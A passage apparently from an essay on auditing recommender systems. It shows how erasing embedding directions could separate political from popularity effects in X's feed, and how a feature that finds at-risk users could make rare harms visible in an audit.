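The right-hand column is most useful when an experiment has found an effect but not its cause. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The ranker might have encoded the posts' politics and used it. Or it might have favoured posts that attract many likes, and those might more often have been conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed did average 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A rule outside the model could also have caused the difference. Observing the feed can't show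 which explanation is right.

With access to the model, an analyst could erase the political direction from the posts' embeddings and rank them again, then do the same for popularity. If the conservative share stays at 17.1% when the political direction is erased but falls to 14.6% when the popularity direction is, popularity is the more likely cause of the imbalance. The result would be less clear if the two directions overlapped. The cause affects what the platform should do, because if it is popularity, removing the political information would leave the imbalance in place.

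Inspection can also help with cases that no experiment has covered. X replaced its ranker in 2026, so the results from 2023 may not apply to the new one. Someone with the production models could run both on the same posts and histories to see whether the new one favours the same content, without waiting seven weeks for an experiment. The comparison would predict what the feed shows, but not how people would react to it.

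Rare cases are easy to miss in an ordinary audit. Suppose 1% of a service's users have histories like those of people with eating disorders, and the recommender shows dieting videos to 20% of them and to 2% of everyone else. In an audit of 1,000 random users, about 22 would see dieting videos, compared with 20 if there were no problem, a difference too small to notice. But if an analyst finds a feature that identifies these users, she can audit 100 of them, and about 20 will see dieting videos, compared with two if there were no problem.

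The service would then have to decide what to do for users who search for dieting videos themselves. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to go against these users' wishes if research shows that the videos harm them.
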